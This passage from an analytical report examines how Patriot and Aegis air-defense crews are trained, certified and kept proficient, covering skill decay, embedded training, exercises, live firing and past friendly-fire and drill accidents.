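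The soldiers put an incomplete understanding of how the system works first, with an average of 6.9. Accepting the system's recommendations without thinking came next to last, at 3.0. Most believed the Army's warnings about the consequences had largely solved that problem, but warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, were more worried about it. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, but the difference is troubling because uncritical trust was one of the likeliest causes of the 2003 shootdowns. The soldiers may be right that training has changed, or they may not recognize the problem in themselves.

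Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven measures:

- Score supervisory skills directly, using standard measures, in addition to recording whether the crew destroyed the missile or protected the friendly aircraft.
- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, and not only which controls to use.
- Help operators form a clear picture, early in training, of how the crew and higher headquarters share information and decisions.
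- Have crews talk through the more distant consequences of an action, using scenarios away from the equipment.
- Teach the teamwork methods that airlines call crew resource management before crews begin simulated battles.
- Teach crews which information they need to follow the situation, and where it comes from.
- Train people in one another's roles before they deploy.

Several of these match known failures. A director who understood why a ready launcher fires would probably have given a different order in 2003. Better teamwork might have led someone on Gettysburg to challenge the captain sooner. Experiments with the oil-rig teams give some support for training people in each other's roles.

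Nobody had tested the seven measures as a program. They come from interviews, observations and earlier research, so they reflect what experienced people believe would help. Direct scoring of supervisory skills deserves priority because, without it, the Army can't tell whether the other six measures work or whether a skill has faded since the last test.

Simulated battles may never do much for vigilance. Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment, but they seldom watch a display for long at home. A busy 45-minute battle trains them to act under sudden pressure, but it doesn't prepare them for the hours of watching that come before an attack.

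### Training on the crew's own consoles

Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Embedded training uses that access to run simulated battles on the operational consoles.

Patriot's own software includes a simulator called the troop proficiency trainer. The computer creates tracks from a prepared scenario and displays them much as it would real radar tracks. The crew identifies the tracks and orders shots with the usual controls, and the software simulates the result instead of launching a missile. Aegis ships have onboard trainers that work similarly. The Navy's Battle Force Tactical Training system can also connect several ships in one simulated battle, even when they are in port. In principle, that could give a cruiser and its carrier some of the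 shared practice that Gettysburg and Truman lacked, without using fuel or waiting for supply ships.

What a crew can practice depends on where the simulated track enters the system. A simple trainer can send finished tracks to the display, but the crew then sees only what the scenario's author thought of. A more elaborate trainer can imitate the signals that the sensors receive, so that the system processes them as it would in combat. The crew is then more likely to see errors such as two tracks swapping identities. Training only on clean, finished tracks would not prepare a crew for false targets caused by radar interference.

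The next table compares embedded training with training on a separate simulator, such as the table-top trainer, based on how each works rather than on measured transfer of skills.

| | Crew's own consoles | Separate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Available wherever the crew deploys, but only when the consoles are free | Available even when the consoles are on watch, if the unit has one nearby |
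| Realism of equipment | High, since the controls and displays are the real ones | Varies from still pictures to a close copy |
| Realism of decisions | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |
| Feedback | Often depends on whoever is aboard or in the battery | Easier to provide where a school or training team runs it |
| Cost | Little extra hardware, but takes up operational equipment and adds wear | Extra equipment, space and staff, but spares the weapon system |
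| Main safety risk | Confusing simulated and real tracks | Learning habits that don't fit the real console |

Feedback may be the weakest part of training on the crew's own equipment. Hawley and colleagues saw many units train by what they call free play, in which soldiers fight a scenario without close supervision or much explanation afterward. They contrast this with deliberate practice under an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad. They report that a student in a practical session at the academy for U.S. air traffic controllers has roughly two instructors, one to coach and one to check particular skills. A Patriot battery may have only one trainer, who also has other duties. The crew can simulate battles on its own consoles, but if it practices the same mistake every week without correction, it may only become more confident in that mistake.

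Hawley and colleagues also doubt that embedded training suits every stage of learning. On older equipment, operators could start with simple manual tasks and work up to harder ones. Patriot's automation does so much that a beginner may never perform the simpler steps. They ask whether operators should first learn on something less automated, but leave the question to future experiments. The concern is greater for a new lieutenant, whose first practice at judging a track may come after the computer has already given an answer, than for experienced crews, who already understand what the computers are doing for them.

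### When the training console is also the weapon

A battery on alert can't freely use its consoles for drills. Each Patriot battery has one engagement control station, so while one crew is on watch there, the other two have nowhere to run a simulated battle unless they have a separate trainer or another battery takes over the watch. A deployed battery may therefore have little chance to train even when its crews have plenty of spare time. A ship has more consoles, but sailors working through a simulated attack aren't giving their full attention to the actual airspace.

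Trainers could insert an occasional simulated track into a live watch. Airport screening software already does something similar. It inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. This keeps screeners alert and measures how often they miss something. Simulated tracks would give air defenders the rare events that a quiet watch lacks and test their vigilance while they are on duty.

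A screener can stop the belt and look again, but a Patriot crew that takes a simulated track for a real one may fire an actual missile or turn its attention away from a real threat. If crews come to expect test tracks, they may also dismiss a real missile as another drill. The safeguards would have to work every time, even when a tired crew changes shifts.

Both kinds of confusion have happened. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet missile launch because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no attack and stood down. They could do this because they had independent sensors and a few minutes to consult them.

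In July 2016, a Taiwanese petty officer preparing for a drill on a ship in harbor launched a real anti-ship missile. The console was in combat mode when it should have been in training mode. The missile hit a fishing boat and killed its captain.

A training mode gives crews one more setting to remember. Drzymala and colleagues heard that Patriot operators can lose track of the situation if they adjust the system and don't return it to the correct mode. Soldiers ranked this problem in the middle of their list, and some dismissed it because training already covered it. The Taiwanese accident suggests that instruction alone is a weak safeguard. A physical lock that prevents a launch during training would protect better than a reminder, but someone would have to remove it quickly if a real attack began.

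Clear labels on simulated tracks reduce the danger that a crew will mistake them for real ones, but they also make the drill less realistic. A crew that sees the word "simulated" beside a track knows that nobody will die if it decides wrongly, and it probably expects a trick. Crews may also carry expectations from the drill back to the watch. After an hour in which almost every simulated track was hostile, they could be quicker to mistake a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder for an enemy. Nobody has measured the size of this effect among air defenders, but expectation contributed to the errors on Vincennes and Gettysburg. A pause and a fresh briefing before the crew resumes its watch would be a simple precaution.

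## Certification, exercises and live firing: whether a qualified crew is a skilled one

A certified crew has shown that it can run its equipment and win the kinds of battle in the test. The test may not include a friendly jet that the computers have labeled as a missile, so passing doesn't show that the crew would recognize the mistake. Exercises and live firing add practice that certification leaves out, but they seldom test that judgment either.

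### Current crews and proficient crews

Military trainers distinguish currency, which means having done the required events recently enough, from proficiency, which means being able to do the job well. A veteran returning from a year in a desk job may be proficient but not current.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose a Patriot crew passed every required drill last month. It set up the battery on time, readied the launchers without missing a step and shot down every simulated missile. But every track in those drills was correctly labeled. The crew is fully current, yet nobody knows whether it would catch a mislabeled jet, and nobody would find out by repeating the same drills next month.

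Adding a few ambiguous tracks to the test helps only if evaluators score them separately. If a test has 40 tracks, two of them mislabeled friendly jets, and the pass mark is 90 percent, a crew that fires at both jets but handles the 38 ordinary tracks correctly scores 95 percent and passes.

Biggs (2008) uses U.S. Strategic Command's definitions in *Missile Defense Certification*, a Navy lieutenant's thesis. Qualification means demonstrating proficiency in a particular skill to a set standard, and certification is the final event that clears a qualified crew for real missions. A qualified crew is therefore skilled at whatever the standard covers, but may lack other skills the job requires. Hawley and Mares use "qualified" more strictly, for crews that can do the whole job, and tell commanders not to assume that certified crews are qualified.

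Currency is a crude measure, but it is hard to fudge because it rests on a date in a training record. Judging proficiency takes good evaluators and fresh scenarios, and a unit that badly needs certified crews may be tempted to grade generously. Hawley and Mares warn against such flexible standards, which they call "rubber rulers."

### The Patriot gunnery tables

The Army trains and certifies Patriot crews through 12 steps called gunnery tables. The deadlines for Tables I to VIII below come from the Army manual that Biggs describes. The battle levels and the 270-day deadline come from one battalion's program, which Hawley and Mares reproduce.

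| Tables | Who trains | What they must show | Deadline after joining the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I to IV, basic | Individuals | The tasks of their own position, and a low-intensity simulated battle (level 5) | 90 days |
| V to VIII, intermediate | Crews | Moving, setting up and starting the system, and a medium-intensity battle by day (level 11) | 180 days |
| IX to XII, advanced | Crews | Much the same tasks at night, and a high-intensity battle (level 16) | 270 days |

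Reticle Aim Levels rate the difficulty of simulated battles on a scale from 1 to 17. According to Graves and colleagues, the Army uses them to make sure soldiers master the individual skills a crew needs and don't attempt battles beyond their ability. Biggs reports that a battle at levels 6 to 11 lasts 45 to 60 minutes and includes equipment breakdowns and a minimum number of attackers. More missiles can therefore make a battle harder even if none of them is harder to identify.

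The U.S. Army's *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* quotes a battalion's master evaluator as saying that passing Table VIII allows a Patriot unit to qualify for deployment. Battalions usually train further once they arrive overseas, but Biggs found that they didn't have to do so before deploying.

Besides the simulated battle, Table VIII covers choosing a site, setting up the system safely, establishing communications and maintaining the equipment, according to Army Captain Corey Robertson's *ADA prepares for expeditionary force mission* (2014). A battery needs all of these to fight, but they take up time and attention that evaluators could give to the crew's decisions.

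Under the rules Biggs describes, a crew must repeat Table VIII every 180 days until it passes Table XII, which it then repeats every year. A crew that reaches the higher standard can therefore go twice as long between certifications. Robertson wrote that units typically did Table VIII twice a year. Both accounts are more than a decade old, so the intervals may have changed.

Whole batteries may rarely have reached the highest level of certification. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* describes the first battery in the Pacific to complete a collective Table XII certification, which included quick missile reloads and sudden changes in alert.

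A battery can also lose its certification early if it falls below the minimum number of crews or if an equipment crew fails an evaluation. It must maintain at least two certified control crews, five launcher crews and two reload teams, plus crews for the radar, the power plant and other equipment.

Reload crews have a test that closely matches their job. Savannah's *Deployed PATRIOT reload crew certifiably ready* describes a crew that had an hour to lift four missile canisters onto a launcher and finished in 53 minutes without missing a step. These crews certify 90 days after getting a new member and every 180 days after that, so the schedule allows for turnover as well as forgetting.

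Graves and colleagues saw crews repeat certification drills until they got them right. This is sensible for training, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of skill. A crew with a 60 percent chance of passing on each try has a 94 percent chance of passing within three tries, but in combat it gets only one.

First-attempt scores would also show whether crews' skills fade between certifications. But in 2008, Army evaluators recorded results by hand on check sheets, and Biggs found no shared database of them. Individual units may have saved their own records, but the Army couldn't easily compare a crew's first attempt in January with its first attempt in July.

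### From a single ship to a strike group

An Aegis ship first trains alone, in what the Navy now calls the basic phase. When Biggs wrote, a typical cruiser or destroyer had to certify in 20 mission areas before deploying, so the crew had to divide its time between air defense and other missions, such as hunting submarines and fighting other ships.

For ballistic missile defense, assessors looked at four areas, which the Navy calls pillars:

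- *Proficiency.* The ship's own training team runs increasingly complex scenarios, and the assessors judge whether the team can train the watch to the standard.
- *Personnel.* Everyone on the watch and training teams must have qualified for their position, and the ship needs graduates of at least 80 percent of the required schools.
- *Management.* The captain has signed the battle orders, and the ship has a plan for replacing people over the coming year.
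- *Material.* The equipment passes an operating test, and the crew uses the ship's built-in training devices where it can.

Only proficiency measures what the crew can do; the other three cover conditions that make skilled performance more likely. The emphasis on the ship's own training team helps on long deployments, because the crew can keep practicing after the assessors leave. But if that team has never thought about mislabeled aircraft, it won't teach anyone else to look for them.

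Two features made the Navy's method better suited than the Army's to detecting skill decay. Ships typically went through a similar event a few months after certifying, to check whether their crews had kept their skills. The Navy also stored detailed results in a central database, which it could in principle have used to measure how much crews forgot, but it has published no such analysis.

Certification for missile defense also required an exercise every quarter, and the result fed into a rating that ran from green to red. A rating that drops gradually matches how skills fade better than a certificate that is valid one day and void the next. But the rating falls when a crew misses a required event, whether or not the crew's skills have declined.

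Two ships that report the same readiness grade may still differ a good deal in how ready they are. In Biggs's example, a ship whose fire-control technician has four years' experience is probably readier than one whose technician has less than a year.

After the basic phase, a ship normally trains with its strike group. This stage ends with the Composite Training Unit Exercise, in which the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts fight simulated battles together at sea for several weeks. However, a ship needed for an urgent mission may skip this stage. According to Biggs, a ship can deploy once it has its own certification, and he suggests that some of the first missile-defense destroyers deployed this way in 2004 and 2005. If such a ship then joined a carrier, it would have trained with its strike group even less than Gettysburg had.

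### How often crews would need to retrain

The decay rate from earlier research gives a first estimate of how often a crew needs a refresher:

months between refreshers = loss the commander will accept ÷ loss per month

Accuracy declines by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month. At that rate, a commander who will accept a loss of 0.25 standard deviations has to retrain the crew after about three months (0.25 ÷ 0.08), while one who will accept a loss of 0.5 can wait about six. These intervals assume that the crew gets no relevant practice between refreshers and that each refresher fully restores the crew's accuracy.

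The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Months until a loss of 0.25 | Months until a loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate, 0.08 a month | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Low end of the estimate, 0.06 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| High end of the estimate, 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Average rate plus the disputed starting loss of 0.25 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Some practice during the gap, 0.02 | 12.5 | 25 |

If the starting loss is real, crews reach the stricter commander's limit on skill loss almost as soon as training ends, so no schedule will work. That commander would have to train crews well above the level they need, so that they are still good enough after losing some skill.

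The last row is a rough guess. It is the average rate minus 0.06, because people in the studies lost about that much less each month when they had some chance to practice. The average already includes some of those people, so the true rate for a crew that drills occasionally could well be higher than 0.02. Still, the row suggests that a little practice every few weeks could help more than a perfectly timed refresher.

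The Army's 180-day interval for Table VIII corresponds to a loss of just under 0.5 at the average rate, and the yearly interval for Table XII to a loss of nearly 1. Neither interval looks reckless for crews that drill regularly between certifications, but a year is a long time for a crew that doesn't.

Crews also start from different levels. Suppose a real attack requires a minimum score, which may be higher than the certification pass mark. A crew that starts one standard deviation above that minimum stays above it for about a year, while a crew that starts 0.25 standard deviations above it stays there for three months. A crew that starts below the minimum needs more initial training instead of a refresher. If the commander delays refresher training until the average crew has fallen to the minimum, about half the crews will already be below it.

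Crews may also forget at different speeds. If half the crews in a battalion lose 0.04 a month and the rest lose 0.12, the average is 0.08, but the faster forgetters reach a loss of 0.25 after about two months and the slower ones after about six. Retraining everyone every three months would be too late for the faster forgetters and would waste the slower ones' time. Testing each crew briefly every month or two, then retraining those whose skills have declined, would address both problems.

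In the 1980s, Army researchers used a method called the User's Decision Aid to predict how well soldiers would retain individual tasks. A trainer answers ten questions about a task, such as how many steps it has, whether they must be done in a fixed order, whether one step prompts the next, whether there is a time limit and whether soldiers can use a written guide. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into the predicted share of soldiers who can still do the task after a given number of months without practice. A commander who wants at least 80 percent of soldiers to be able to do the task can look up when the predicted share falls below that and schedule training before then.

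A method that predicts how many soldiers can do the job is more useful to a commander than one that reports a loss in standard deviations. It also gives each task its own schedule, so crews would practice a long launch sequence done from memory sooner than a short one with a checklist. But it suits tasks with known steps. Deciding whether a track is really a missile has no fixed steps, so the method offers little help with the skill that matters most here.

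### What large exercises add

Some skills take more than one crew to practice. A Patriot lieutenant has to get a decision from headquarters over a busy radio, and a cruiser's crew has to know which of the carrier's jets are in the air. Large exercises let people rehearse these exchanges with the colleagues they will depend on.

They can also present ambiguity better than a scripted drill does. Real aircraft fly late, take unexpected routes and sometimes have faulty transponders. Because most of the aircraft are friendly, crews practice holding fire, which they rarely do in a battle full of incoming missiles.

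A big exercise gives each crew few decisions to make. Planners have to bring ships and aircraft together at set times, so a watch that is asleep during the main attack may learn very little. Everyone also knows that an attack is coming, and the group's overall success can hide one crew's mistakes.

A good review afterward helps with that last problem. Hawley and Mares attribute much of the success of the Army's combat training centers to the effort put into reviewing each battle. But when they wrote in 2007, air-defense units didn't routinely take part in rotations at the National Training Center, the best known of these sites.

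Exercises on this scale are too rare to maintain a skill by themselves. In recent years the Navy has planned around cycles of about 36 months, in which a strike group trains together and then deploys. Many sailors who take part in one group exercise will leave before the next. Shorter sessions by radio and data link between a cruiser and its carrier could maintain the skill between exercises, provided the two ships' actual watch teams take part.

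### When a drill becomes a real attack

On the night of 1 October 1992, the carrier USS Saratoga and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet were on opposing sides of a NATO exercise in the Aegean Sea. Officers on Saratoga decided to practice an attack with Sea Sparrow, a short-range missile the carrier normally used to defend itself. They had the missile team woken without notice, and some of its members didn't know the attack was a drill.

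The team prepared the missiles as it would for combat. One operator used the phrase "arm and tune," which to those at the consoles meant preparing a live missile to fire. The officers running the drill didn't understand the phrase and let the sequence continue. Saratoga fired two missiles, which hit Muavenet and killed five of its crew, including the captain.

The accident happened because the officers and the operators had different ideas about what they were doing and lacked agreed words to expose the difference. It wasn't a case of skill decay, since the missile team seems to have remembered its procedure well. More practice at firing quickly would have made the problem worse.

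The accident also shows why realistic drills are dangerous. A crew that doesn't know whether an attack is real will behave as it would in combat, which is what a trainer wants to measure, but it will also launch a real missile if nothing physically prevents it. Surprise drills on loaded weapons therefore need a lock on the launcher, a standard phrase that everyone understands to mean "simulated," and one person whose only job is to stop the drill.

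People can also mistake a real attack for a drill. On 11 September 2001, during a large exercise, Boston's air traffic control center called the military's air-defense sector about a hijacked airliner, and the person who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise." The delay was brief, and the commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the extra staff on duty for the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response.

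### What a live shot teaches

The number of real missiles crews fire in training isn't public. The Department of the Army's *Standards in Training Commission* (2012) moved the tables that allot training ammunition, including those for Patriot, into a system that requires a military access card. It also says that simulators may be the only way to train some critical tasks for which the Army doesn't provide resources.

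In DVIDS's *ADA batteries keep Patriot missiles going*, a soldier says Patriot crews can't fire at will because each missile costs $2.5 million, so certification relies heavily on simulation. Newer interceptors cost more. With 15 battalions of four batteries, and two certified crews per battery, the Army would have 120 crews. Giving each crew one missile a year would cost $300 million at the soldier's price. It would also use up 15 percent of a stock of about 800 missiles, the size analysts estimated in July 2026. It is therefore very unlikely that every crew fires once a year, though this doesn't show how many do.

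Live firings that become public tend to be special events. In July 2021 a Patriot unit fired at target drones over Queensland, the system's first firing in Australia. At Formidable Shield, an exercise held every two years off Scotland, American and allied warships fire at real targets, some of them ballistic.

A live shot tests the entire system, from the radar to the missile's motor, and can reveal faults that simulation software leaves out. The crew also handles a real missile, goes through the real safety checks and feels the launch, which a simulator can't fully reproduce. Someone who has done that once may hesitate less the next time.

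Live firing teaches crews almost nothing about whether to fire. Range staff clear the area of other aircraft, and the target flies an agreed path during an agreed period, so the right decision is always to shoot. Trainers could in theory send a friendly jet through first to see whether the crew holds fire, but nobody should risk a pilot's life on that test, so it has to be simulated.

One successful live shot is weak evidence of skill, because a crew that would mishandle one shot in five still has an 80 percent chance of getting a single shot right. For the price of that shot, a unit could buy many hours of simulated battles in which the crew has to make dozens of decisions. Live firing is better suited to checking equipment and building confidence than to maintaining a crew's judgment.

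### What crowds training out

Even a good training program needs equipment and time, and Patriot units have often been short of both. *Military Readiness* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined reset, the process in which battalions returning from the Middle East send their equipment to a depot for repair. The Army allowed 180 days for this, but only one of the seven battalions that went through reset in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 got all its equipment back on time.

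For two of the six late battalions, the delay was deliberate. The depot installed upgrades during reset, which added 60 days but avoided a separate job of about four months. The other four were late for reasons including missing parts, unexpected damage and slow transport, which could leave the depot with only 120 of the 180 days. The Army hadn't worked out which cause mattered most.

The schedule left little time for practice even when the depot met it. A battalion had to be ready to deploy again on day 181, and its last equipment could arrive on day 180. The depot returned items as it finished them, so some would have arrived earlier, but a crew can't practice setting up a complete battery without its radar. Units undergoing reset didn't receive a spare set of equipment.

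Battalions borrowed equipment from neighbors that weren't deployed. They also trained on simulators, which brigade officials called a stopgap because soldiers could practice individual tasks but not work as a unit. Once the equipment arrived, some battalions crammed their training into evenings, with a result one commander called "sufficient, but not optimal."

The commanders also told GAO that their units were well enough trained to deploy. They may be right, but this is their own judgment, and commanders have reasons not to report otherwise. The equipment delays did the most harm to field exercises and tasks that involve moving the system. A lieutenant could still have practiced with doubtful tracks on a laptop, so late equipment is a poor excuse if crews didn't do that during reset.

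Over the same four years, the Army's Patriot equipment met its goal of being fully usable at least 90 percent of the time. So crews could have working equipment but little time to practice on it together.

Deployments have since become longer. By July 2025 one battalion had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days, or nearly three 180-day certification periods. A deployed crew can still certify, as the reload crew that Savannah describes did, and it may learn a lot if attacked. But it can't take its consoles off alert whenever it wants to train, and it is far from the schools and large ranges at home.

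Turnover undermines certification more directly, because the Army certifies a crew and then moves its members. Suppose that each of three soldiers keeps the same seat for 24 months and that they joined at unrelated times. The chance that all three are still there six months after certification is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent, so more than half of such crews would have at least one new member before their certificate ran out.

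Keeping crews together for longer would help, but Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which training in crew coordination worked just as well. If that carries over to air defense, a unit could teach everyone the same way of sharing information and raising doubts, so that newcomers fit in quickly. Flying a helicopter and judging radar tracks are different enough that someone should test this before relying on it.

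In 2026 the Army merged operator and maintainer jobs, so the same soldiers run and repair the equipment. One argument for the merger is that a battery with more soldiers who can operate a console should find it easier to maintain two certified crews. The battery also loses less time waiting for a specialist when something breaks. Someone who repairs a radar may also understand better why it sometimes shows targets that don't exist.

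The case against the merger is that soldiers have limited time. Patriot's fire-control soldiers already had the title "operator/maintainer" when Graves and colleagues studied them. Their 20-week course covered setting up, running and maintaining the system, as well as communications, identifying targets and basic tactics. Adding more repair work without adding time would leave less for the other subjects. Learning to replace a radar part also doesn't teach a soldier why the software might label a jet as a missile. The merger's effect will depend on how many hours soldiers still have to practice making decisions, which the Army should measure before and after the change.

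### What the Navy changed after Gettysburg

The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shooting with 15 training initiatives and spending to correct Aegis. Few details of the training are public, so outsiders can't tell how many initiatives concern the watch on a single ship and how many the strike group.

According to Hawley and Mares, more than ten years of research after the Vincennes disaster led the Navy to conclude that Aegis operators need to practice thinking beyond routine drills, and that ships have to train teams as well as individuals. Yet 36 years after Vincennes, Gettysburg's watch still accepted a false picture of the battle. The Navy may never have fully applied the research, its crews may have lost what they had learned, or the training may have worked on most ships and failed on this one.

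The findings on Gettysburg suggest that the initiatives would have to change three things. Crews need to practice with IFF and Link 16 failing without warning. Sailors need to practice stopping a captain who is about to make a mistake, in drills where the captain is sometimes right. Most of all, a cruiser needs time at sea with its carrier, which new courses can't provide.
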